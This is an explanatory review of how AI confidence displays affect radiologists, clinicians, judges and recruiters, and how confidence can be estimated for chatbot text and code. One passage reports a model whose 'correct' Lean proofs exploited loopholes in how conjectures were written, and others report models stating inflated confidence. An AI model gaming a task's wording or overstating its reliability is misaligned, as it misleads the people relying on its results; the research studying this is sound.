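Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, the AI gives one patient a 40% probability of having it, and 40% of patients with this output have the disease. Across all patients, the likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) = 6, which looks like strong evidence of disease. A radiologist who starts at 30% and uses the weights above will raise the estimate to about 43%. But suppose the X-ray has a shadow that both the radiologist and the AI have detected, and the AI usually gives 70% when the disease causes such a shadow. For this kind of X-ray, 40% is evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should have lowered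 the estimate, perhaps to 20%.

In the experiment, this model predicted a move in the wrong direction for 22.5% of assessments. On those, seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' judgment. On another 25.1%, where the model predicted a move in the right direction without overshooting, estimates came 9.5 points closer. On the remaining 52.4%, where radiologists could overshoot, estimates ended up 3.2 points further away. These effects nearly cancel out, which is why estimates didn't improve on average.

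This explanation warrants caution because the researchers had not preregistered the model and radiologists varied a lot (48% improved with the AI's help). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports part of the explanation, since its participants also gave AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues compared showing radiologists the AI's probabilities with giving them no AI help, so their experiment can't show whether radiologists would have done better or worse with a bare verdict of "disease" or "no disease".

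Agarwal and colleagues propose using the AI's confidence to assign cases instead of displaying it. The AI would decide alone when it is confident, and a radiologist would usually decide the rest without seeing its output. If missing a disease is very harmful, radiologists would handle about half the cases. This policy closely resembles the best practical strategy in the respiratory distress study. However, it wastes information, because a radiologist who correctly combined the AI's output with their own assessment would do better still. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training might help radiologists do this, but they did not test it.

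### Trials that vary only the display

Software could also do part of the calculation for the clinician. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial of this idea with 100 clinicians and eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Clinicians will first estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history. They will then see either the AI's probabilities or their own estimates updated with the AI's likelihood ratios. If a clinician starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 6, the new odds are 6 to 4 and the screen would show 60%.

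The trial will also vary whether the AI's output comes with a 95% confidence interval, which makes four combinations. Half of the cases each clinician sees will have deliberately misleading AI predictions. The trial can therefore test whether an interval makes clinicians more sceptical of bad advice, or only more sceptical in general, as the histogram mostly did with pharmacists. In May 2026, UCSF listed the trial as not yet recruiting.

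Automatic updating should fix the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found, provided clinicians accept the new figure. It will not fix the other error, double-counting, unless the likelihood ratio allows for what the clinician already knows. If the AI's prediction draws on the same patient history as the clinician's first estimate, multiplying the two counts that history twice.

FindATrial's *How different AI displays change clinicians' confidence when predicting preterm birth* describes a Danish trial in which about 125 obstetricians and trainees will judge written cases with the AI's prediction shown as either a yes-or-no answer or a percentage risk. The radiology experiment lacked this simpler comparison, in which both groups get AI advice but only one sees a probability.

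## Risk scores in court and rankings in hiring

Judges who decide on bail and recruiters who choose whom to interview often don't learn whether they were right. A defendant jailed until trial cannot reoffend on bail, and a rejected applicant has no record in the job. Outcomes exist only for people who were released or hired. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it makes an AI system's confidence hard to check.

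Suppose a tool gives each of 200 defendants a 30% risk of rearrest before trial. Judges release 150 and detain 50, and police rearrest 30 of the 150, or 20%. The court's records can't show whether the tool overstated the risk, because nobody observed what the 50 detained defendants would have done if released. The judges may have detained the people who looked most dangerous. If 30 of those 50 would have been rearrested, the rate for the whole group is 60 in 200, the 30% that the tool reported. If only 10 would have been, the rate is 40 in 200, or 20%, and the tool did overstate the risk.

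For defendants with risk score $s$, the true rate of rearrest is

$$P(\text{rearrest} \mid s) = P(\text{released} \mid s)\,P(\text{rearrest} \mid s, \text{released}) + P(\text{detained} \mid s)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the share of detained defendants whom police would have rearrested if judges had released them. Nobody observes $x$. In the example, the true rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × $x$, which could be anything from 15% to 40%.

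More records of the same kind do not narrow this range, but it does narrow if a court assigns cases at random and some judges are more lenient than others. The lenient judges' releases then show what happens to some of the people whom stricter judges would have detained. The range is usually much wider in hiring. If a company hires 5 of 1,000 applicants and 4 of them do well, the share of all applicants who would have done well could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.9%.

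The problem also affects prediction sets, since a set calibrated on released defendants has no coverage guarantee for the kind of people judges detain. And it distorts what judges can learn from experience. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a crime committed on release looks like the judge's mistake, but nobody can tell whether a particular detention was unnecessary.

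Experiments also leave out detained defendants, because researchers need known outcomes to grade participants' predictions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) started with records of 151,461 felony defendants and used 47,141, all of whom courts had released. Their results may not apply to the defendants whom judges consider most dangerous.

There is very little direct evidence on uncertainty displays in either field. No published experiment appears to have shown working judges the same risk score with and without a confidence interval, or as a percentage and as a category. There appear to be no such experiments with recruiters and rankings either. Most of the studies below tested members of the public, and in the studies that observed professionals, something other than the display of uncertainty varied.

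### The warnings Wisconsin requires

A risk score expresses uncertainty about what a defendant will do. The score itself is also uncertain, and an interval could show by how much. The tools that judges saw in Wisconsin and Kentucky gave neither a percentage nor an interval.

In Wisconsin the tool was COMPAS, a commercial product that rates defendants' risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His presentence report included high COMPAS scores on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret.

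In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, with limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that makes five points:

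- The developer does not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
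- COMPAS was meant for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but none of them includes an error rate. The caution about minority offenders comes closest to helping with a particular case, since it suggests that some scores may be too high, but a judge cannot tell by how much. The required warning also omits the findings of a 2010 California study cited in the court's opinion, in which the general reoffending scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 for predictive accuracy and the violence scale did not.

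The caution about groups applies to any probability. A judge still has good reason to treat a 60% risk differently from a 20% risk, but the warning doesn't help the judge do so because it doesn't convert scores into rates.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. One insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to apply if considering the score changes the sentence. The other would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked.

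Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. An estimate can change without crossing the threshold for detaining a defendant, just as a doctor's can change without crossing the threshold for a biopsy.

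The result held up when Engel and Grgić-Hlača varied the design. Plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction straight away instead of first deciding alone, and when the sample contained more violent crimes. Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers clearly changed behaviour. People then followed the advice less, but in the wrong cases, when it was closer to the truth.

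This is good evidence that the wording of the warning is not the main problem. It is weaker evidence about Wisconsin's courts, because the participants were not judges and decided on bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing. A judge who reads the same warning in every report might give it even less attention than a participant seeing it for the first time, or might have the training to take it seriously.

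### What people do with a risk score

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) had 103 people predict whether each of fifty defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, and answered again. The screen always showed that the program was right for 68% of defendants.

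Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, well below what people would have achieved by copying the program. People changed only 390 of 5,150 answers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the 68% figure may have discouraged people from relying on the program. They also say the Wisconsin court requires an accuracy figure, but the warning set out in *Loomis* doesn't include one.

They report that people reacted more to predictions that a defendant would not reoffend, changing 8.45% of their answers after those predictions and 5.7% after predictions of reoffending. But people had initially disagreed with predictions of no reoffending far more often. As a share of initial disagreements, predictions of reoffending had the larger effect, reducing disagreements by 26% (from 309 to 229), compared with 18% (from 1,149 to 939) for predictions of no reoffending.

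Participants never saw how confident the program was, but they still disagreed with its advice more often on uncertain cases, which the researchers identified by COMPAS scores near the middle of the scale. When the program predicted reoffending, people were about five percentage points less likely to agree for each step towards the middle, on a five-step scale.

Part of the explanation must be that people and the program use the same facts. They agreed on 71.7% of answers before any advice appeared. Both would probably predict that a young defendant with a dozen convictions will reoffend, and both predictions would be less certain for a defendant with a mixed record. If so, a confidence score would mostly mark cases that people already find difficult. This resembles the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where scores changed reliance but not accuracy.

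Green and Chen ran several experiments in which people estimated risk as a percentage. In *Disparate Interactions*, 554 participants each judged 25 defendants, and some participants saw a risk assessment tool's percentage. Those who saw it still did worse than the tool. Participants who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse. The tool also influenced participants 25.9% more strongly when it pulled their estimates upward for black defendants than when it did so for white defendants, so the same display can have unequal effects.

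Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared six ways of presenting the task to 1,156 people. They scored each prediction as

$$1 - (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated risk and $y$ is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed a court date and 0 otherwise. Higher scores are better. The table gives the averages for four of the six presentations and for the tool alone.

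| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| The tool's percentage | 0.774 |
| The tool's percentage, after a first estimate of their own | 0.782 |
| The tool's percentage, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 |
| (Tool alone) | 0.803 |

The other two presentations, an explanation of the score and an answer form filled in with the tool's percentage, did not differ significantly from the plain percentage.

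Seeing outcomes removed nearly all of the benefit. After the first case, the share of predictions that matched the tool's fell from 42.9% to an average of 26.4%, and people's predictions moved towards 0% and 100%. Every outcome is a yes or a no, so a prediction of 30% never looks exactly right. But if a defendant's true risk is 30%, that prediction earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for a prediction of 0%.

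Similar feedback did help in Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots, but there the confidence scores predicted almost perfectly whether the AI was right. Green and Chen's tool, like those in real courts, separated the two groups of defendants only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66. People can't learn much from forty cases when the outcomes depend so heavily on chance.

Green and Chen also conclude that people failed to adjust their reliance to the quality of the predictions. In three of the five presentations that included the tool's percentage, people relied on the percentage less when it was closer to the outcome. This is discouraging, but no one could fully meet the standard because, like the usual definition of appropriate reliance, it judges people by outcomes they could not have known. A fairer test would check whether people relied less on the tool for the kinds of defendants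 for whom its predictions are systematically wrong.

Risk scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or government home improvement loans. The study separates estimating risk from weighing it against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. Scores made the estimates more accurate, but they also made bail decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, people became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%.

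The Wisconsin warnings changed estimates but not decisions. With these scores, decisions changed by more than the new estimates could explain. An experiment that recorded only estimates or only decisions would miss part of a display's effect.

Green and Chen describe another team's experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment is closer to the courtroom than most of the evidence, but it compared having a risk assessment with having none, so it does not show whether an interval or a different format would have changed the effect.

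### A recommendation added to an unchanged prediction

Albright studied about 131,000 real bail decisions made by Kentucky judges from 2011 to 2013. Each defendant received between 0 and 24 points on a checklist. Court officers then told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points. Judges therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14.

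In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release if a defendant's risk was low or moderate. The law did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group. Relative to that group, decisions not to require money rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

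Some of this rise may have come from the risk level rather than the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges already did so, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges seem to have used the level in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

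Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In the paper's model, a judge compares the expected cost of requiring money with the expected cost of not requiring it. The first is the probability that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, $P(d)$, times the cost to the judge of a detention, $c_d$. The second is the probability of misconduct on release, $P(m)$, times the cost of a visible mistake, $c_m$. The judge requires money when

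$$P(m) \times c_m > P(d) \times c_d.$$

Suppose requiring money leads to detention half the time, and a judge loses 2 units of reputation for each detention and 10 for each visible mistake. The judge will require money if the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the blame for a mistake, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk then goes free without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

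A confidence display is meant to improve the estimate of $P(m)$, the other part of the inequality. If judges are mainly worried about blame, better estimates may matter less than who has endorsed the decision. An interval could even make judges more cautious, since releasing someone with a risk of "15%, possibly 30%" would be harder to defend afterwards.

Besides blame, possible explanations include judges wanting to comply with the legislature's wishes or to avoid having to give a reason. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* cites an earlier analysis of the same law, in which the share of defendants released without paying rose only to 35% and then fell back. Albright left out minor offences for which the law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, which may explain some of the difference. Neither figure shows whether judges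 became better at choosing whom to release.

### What "12th best" means

Recruiters often see a ranking of applicants instead of a score for each one. A rank looks precise, but it depends on small differences between many applicants' uncertain scores.

Suppose hiring software scores 1,000 applicants on a 100-point scale. The 12th-ranked applicant has 84 and the 40th has 81, and each score has a 90% margin of error of 6 points. The 12th applicant's true score could be anywhere from 78 to 90, and the 40th's from 75 to 87. These ranges overlap so much that the scores can't reliably show which applicant is better.

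A set of ranks expresses this directly by listing every position that an applicant could plausibly hold. If applicant $i$ has a score interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and there are $n$ applicants,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \#\{j : l_j > u_i\}, \qquad \text{worst rank} = n - \#\{j : u_j < l_i\},$$

where # means the number of applicants $j$ who meet the condition. The best rank counts only rivals who are clearly better, and the worst rank leaves out only those who are clearly worse. Suppose nobody scored above 93, 400 people scored at least 72 and 600 scored at least 69. The applicant listed 12th could be anywhere from 1st to 400th, and the one listed 40th anywhere from 1st to 600th.

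Even these wide sets are too narrow to trust for everyone at once. If each interval has a 10% chance of missing the true score, about 100 of the 1,000 will miss, and any rank that depends on them may be wrong. A simple way to have a 90% chance that all the intervals contain the true scores is to make each one wide enough to have a 99.99% chance. With normally distributed errors, that widens the margin from 6 points to about 14.

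Sets of ranks also don't show how likely one applicant is to be better than another. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the two applicants, there is about a 72% chance that the one ranked 12th is better than the one ranked 40th. A recruiter with one place to fill should still prefer the 12th, other things being equal. Sets are more useful as a warning against treating small differences in rank as decisive, for example when an interview or a work sample could distinguish the two applicants more reliably.

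The cutoff for a shortlist matters more than the order within it. In a 2025 IBM case study, recruiters would see 50 of 1,000 candidates. Uncertainty shown beside those 50 names can't help the candidate in 51st place, who may have missed the list by a fraction of a point. Recruiters could act on that uncertainty only if they saw who was close to the cutoff, or if the software varied the length of the list. IBM's evidence from recruiters came from focus groups, which can show what recruiters say they want but not whom they would interview.

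The selective-labels problem also affects the margins of error. If a "true score" means how well someone would do the job, the software's developers can check those margins only for people the company hired.

### Better advice and less effort

Recruiters may also respond to a reliable system by paying less attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, accepted the AI's choice more often, and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

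This is some of the best evidence on working recruiters, and it suggests that a label of "95% confident" might lead them to skim a résumé, as they did when given a generally good system. Skimming would make sense if the AI's confident answers were almost always right, but it would be a mistake if the recruiter would have noticed something the AI could not. However, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the whole system, not the confidence shown for each applicant. A display that also marked the doubtful cases might lead recruiters to spend the saved time on those.

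The software can also make a recommendation only when it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe each case by what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one. They assume that recommending an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. A recommendation then helps only if the person would otherwise be wrong and would comply. It does harm if the person would have been right but complies with bad advice.

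Suppose a recruiter working alone makes the right decision on 70 of 100 applicants, and the AI on 74. They disagree on 36. The AI is right in 16 of the 20 disagreements about applicants with conventional careers, but in only 4 of the 16 about applicants with unusual careers. The recruiter is right in the rest. The recruiter follows half of the AI's good recommendations and half of its bad ones.

| Policy | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions lost | Total right |
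|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Recommend for everyone | 10 | 8 | 72 |
| Recommend for conventional careers only | 8 | 2 | 76 |

When hiring software withholds the AI recommendations that would do more harm than good, recruiters make better decisions than either they or the AI would make alone. This doesn't require recruiters to get better at judging the AI's advice.

A designer deciding when to show a recruiter the AI's advice needs more than a confidence score. The score may be high for an applicant the recruiter would have judged correctly anyway, or low for one the recruiter would be even more likely to misjudge. The designer also needs to know how people decide without help, how they respond to advice and which decisions were right. In real hiring, selective labels make it hard to know which decisions were right. McLaughlin and Spiess address this shortage of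 data by deriving recommendations that perform as well as possible in the worst case.

The approach was illustrated with an online experiment that simulated hiring, so it remains untested on recruiters with real vacancies. Recruiters might also start to treat the absence of advice as a judgment of the applicant. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) separately supports the general idea. In a large experiment, an algorithm that gave advice only when it was likely to help the user improved people's decisions.

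Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same applicant different scores, so an applicant's chances might depend on which model the institution adopted. A single confidence score can miss this uncertainty. A 2026 field experiment on admissions (n = 19,545) randomly varied which of two such models supplied the score and found that the choice had little effect on who was admitted.

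That is reassuring for applicants who worry about an arbitrary choice of software, though how reassuring depends on the reason. The two models may have agreed about most applicants near the cutoff, or admissions staff may have given the score little weight. The experiment tested sensitivity to the choice of model and did not show staff how uncertain the scores were. Telling them that a second, equally good model disagreed about an applicant would convey that uncertainty, and could have quite a different effect.

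## What must hold for the findings to apply to generated text and code

Most of the experiments so far tested a system that gave one label, one number or a short list. The argument that their findings also apply to a chatbot's three paragraphs, or to a hundred lines of code, rests on five premises:

1. The confidence is about a definite event, such as "this patch is a melanoma".
2. The system can estimate the probability of that event.
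3. The reader takes the signal to mean that event.
4. A reader who gets a warning of doubt can do better than the system.
5. The reader gets feedback from which to learn what the signal is worth.

Single predictions don't always meet these conditions either. A skin classifier can meet the first two. But in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was low, and judges rarely find out what a detained defendant would have done. If a display failed for one of these reasons, it will probably fail for text too. Successes are harder to generalize to text because they depended on most of the conditions holding at once.

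Only experiments with readers can show how people interpret the signal and whether they can improve on a doubtful answer. The other three premises depend mostly on the output, the system and the circumstances in which people use it.

### The event behind the number

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the dark patch contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. On average, 9.5 of the ten are true, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A designer could justify printing either "95% confident" or "60% confident" under the answer. A doctor needs the 95% figure if she is using only the recommended margin of skin, and the 60% figure if she plans to follow the whole answer.

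Without independence, the chance that everything is true could be higher or lower. If each of $n$ claims has probability $p$ of being true, then

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1 - n(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; p.$$

If an answer makes ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the claims are always all true or all false. Medical answers probably fall in between, because a wrong diagnosis tends to make the advice on treatment and follow-up wrong too. So even perfect confidence scores for the separate claims don't determine the confidence for the whole answer.

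An answer can also be bad even if every claim in it is true. For example, an answer about removing a melanoma may make ten true statements but omit that the patient's blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. The probability that the answer is safe to follow is then low, even though the probability that all its claims are true is high.

Other requests have several good answers. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, the event could be that the answer is on a list of acceptable animals. But there is no such list for a letter telling a patient about a diagnosis, and one letter can be better than another without either being incorrect.

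Sometimes the question is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A confidence of 80% in "Scarlett Johansson" could be the chance that she voiced the snake in the 2016 film, or the chance that the user meant that film.

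Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, trace uncertainty to three stages: how someone words the request, which words the model generates, and how someone interprets the result. They argue that anyone measuring uncertainty must specify which stages may vary and which property of the answer matters, such as its wording, meaning or correctness. A percentage shown under a chatbot's answer usually comes without either piece of information.

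Code has this problem too, even though a program either passes its tests or fails them, because tests cover only some inputs. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe a generated program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbours. Their tests caught the mistake, but a weaker set in which the relevant pair was always adjacent would have missed it. A program can also pass every functional test and still have a security vulnerability. According to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), earlier research on confidence in generated code looked only at whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

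A computer-checked proof can be correct without resolving the question mathematicians meant to ask. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open conjectures in geometry, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two of its correct solutions exploited gaps in how the problems were written. One problem, for example, accidentally allowed a quantity to be zero, which made its equation impose no condition. The AUROC, a measure of how well the model's confidence separated successes from failures, shifted between 0.66 and 0.72 depending on whether these two solutions were counted as successes or failures.

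### Splitting text into claims and testing code

One reply is that designers can choose a narrower event. They can split a text into claims, each true or false, and attach a confidence score to each, or judge code by whether it passes a given set of tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the usual calibration formulas need only a confidence score for each item and a judgment of whether the item is correct. Both are already available for multiple-choice questions, short factual answers, mathematics with a known result, and code with tests.

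Findings about classifiers could apply to much of what people ask chatbots. A question about the dose of a drug, for example, has a short answer that is right or wrong, so a chatbot's confidence in that answer could work much like a classifier's.

Correctness is harder to score in longer answers. "Remove the patch within two weeks with a one-centimetre margin" could count as one claim or three, so the share of true claims depends partly on how the text is divided. Nine accurate background facts can also raise the score of an answer that gets the dose wrong, and dividing an answer into claims doesn't reveal what it omits. Researchers can check generated code against held-back tests, but a user with a thorough set of tests would run them and have less need for a confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider both confidence and correctness still undefined for open-ended text.

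Designers can therefore satisfy the premise of a definite event, but often by choosing one narrower than what the reader cares about. For example, "each sentence is true" and "the program passes these tests" are definite events, but it may be much less certain whether the doctor can act on the answer or whether the program does what its user wanted.

### Probabilities from the model's own words

Once there is an event, the system needs a way to estimate its probability. A language model already produces probabilities as it writes. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. For a request $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, this is

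$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 0.37. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root, which brings the figure back to 0.99. Both numbers measure only how predictable the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be true.

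Rathnasuriya and Yang tested how much this matters for code, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. On a set of 164 short tasks, one of the models, CodeLlama, gave its tokens an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. On a harder set of 1,140 tasks, the order reversed, with 0.943 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones. Looking only at the least predictable tenth of the tokens didn't reliably help.

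They also ranked programs by confidence and kept only the top tenth. This raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66% on one set of tasks, but on the hardest set, none of its top tenth were correct. None of the 17 measures of uncertainty computed from the generated code reached an AUROC above 0.70 for separating failures from successes, and the best measure differed from model to model.

Engineers can rescale such scores to make them calibrated, but this adds little information. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), where lower is better. Rescaling CodeLlama's average confidence improved its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But the model was right 46% of the time on those tasks, so assigning 46% to every program would also have scored 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54).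 Like a classifier that prints "70%" on every image, the rescaled scores were calibrated but barely helped distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model writes in its output, in words or as a number. It works with any system that can answer a question, including commercial ones that don't provide token probabilities.

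On multiple-choice questions, the best current models give fairly accurate probabilities that their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered mathematics, physical reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% would expect to score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

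These scores combine accuracy with calibration, so they slightly favor accurate models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.143 without identifying any doubtful answers.

Calibration also changes with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and mostly underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. One task was to guess the age at which someone had died, given their sex and an age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of success was 9.6%. Models designed to reason before answering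 were much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others.

The right correction to a score depends on how hard the question is for the model, which a user often can't tell. Subtracting nine points from every score would not work, because the error changes sign.

Research mathematics is an extreme case. Khaitan and colleagues had a model list open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The estimates still had some value for distinguishing the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

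The 51-point gap probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence. Choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select overestimates, even if the estimates are right on average across all problems. The model also made these forecasts before starting work, and a model may judge a finished proof more accurately than its chances of finding one. Still, a mathematician deciding which conjecture to give the model could use the ranking but should ignore the percentages.

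Models can also express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a given phrase stands for a stable level of confidence, even if a human would attach a different level to it. They estimated a model's underlying confidence from how rarely its repeated answers contradicted each other. For each of 13 models, they calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same phrase on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, and by 12 to 29 points on different kinds of question. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. So "it is likely" may reflect quite a different level of confidence in an answer about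 history than in one about medicine.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer commercial models judge other models' work, their verdicts fit their own stated confidence better than older models' verdicts did. The reported improvement is in consistency, though, and a model can be consistently overconfident.

### Asking the same question many times

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and see whether the answers agree. Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, so semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. A second model first groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If $P(C)$ is the share of answers in group $C$, the entropy is

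$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\ln P(C).$$

Suppose the doctor's question gets ten answers. Six mean "melanoma", three mean "benign mole" and one means something else. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10$ or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero.

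Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question differ in meaning, not how likely any one of them is to be right. The doctor would therefore see 0.90 whether the screen showed "melanoma" or the answer that came up only once. A designer could instead show the share of sampled answers that agree with the one shown, which is 60% for "melanoma", but would still have to check whether answers with a 60% share are right 60% of the time.

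The method's main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answers each medical exam question eight times. All eight first answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

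Agreement still gives some information, since 87% of the unanimous answers to the exam questions were right. But it can't be used to tell the 646 right answers from the 100 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tried to tell them apart by showing the model evidence against its answer and asking again. In their tests, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. At rates of 20% and 4%, it would change 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 26 of the 646 right ones. A changed answer would then have a 43% chance of having been wrong, so it would be well worth checking, but 80 of the 100 wrong answers would stay the same.

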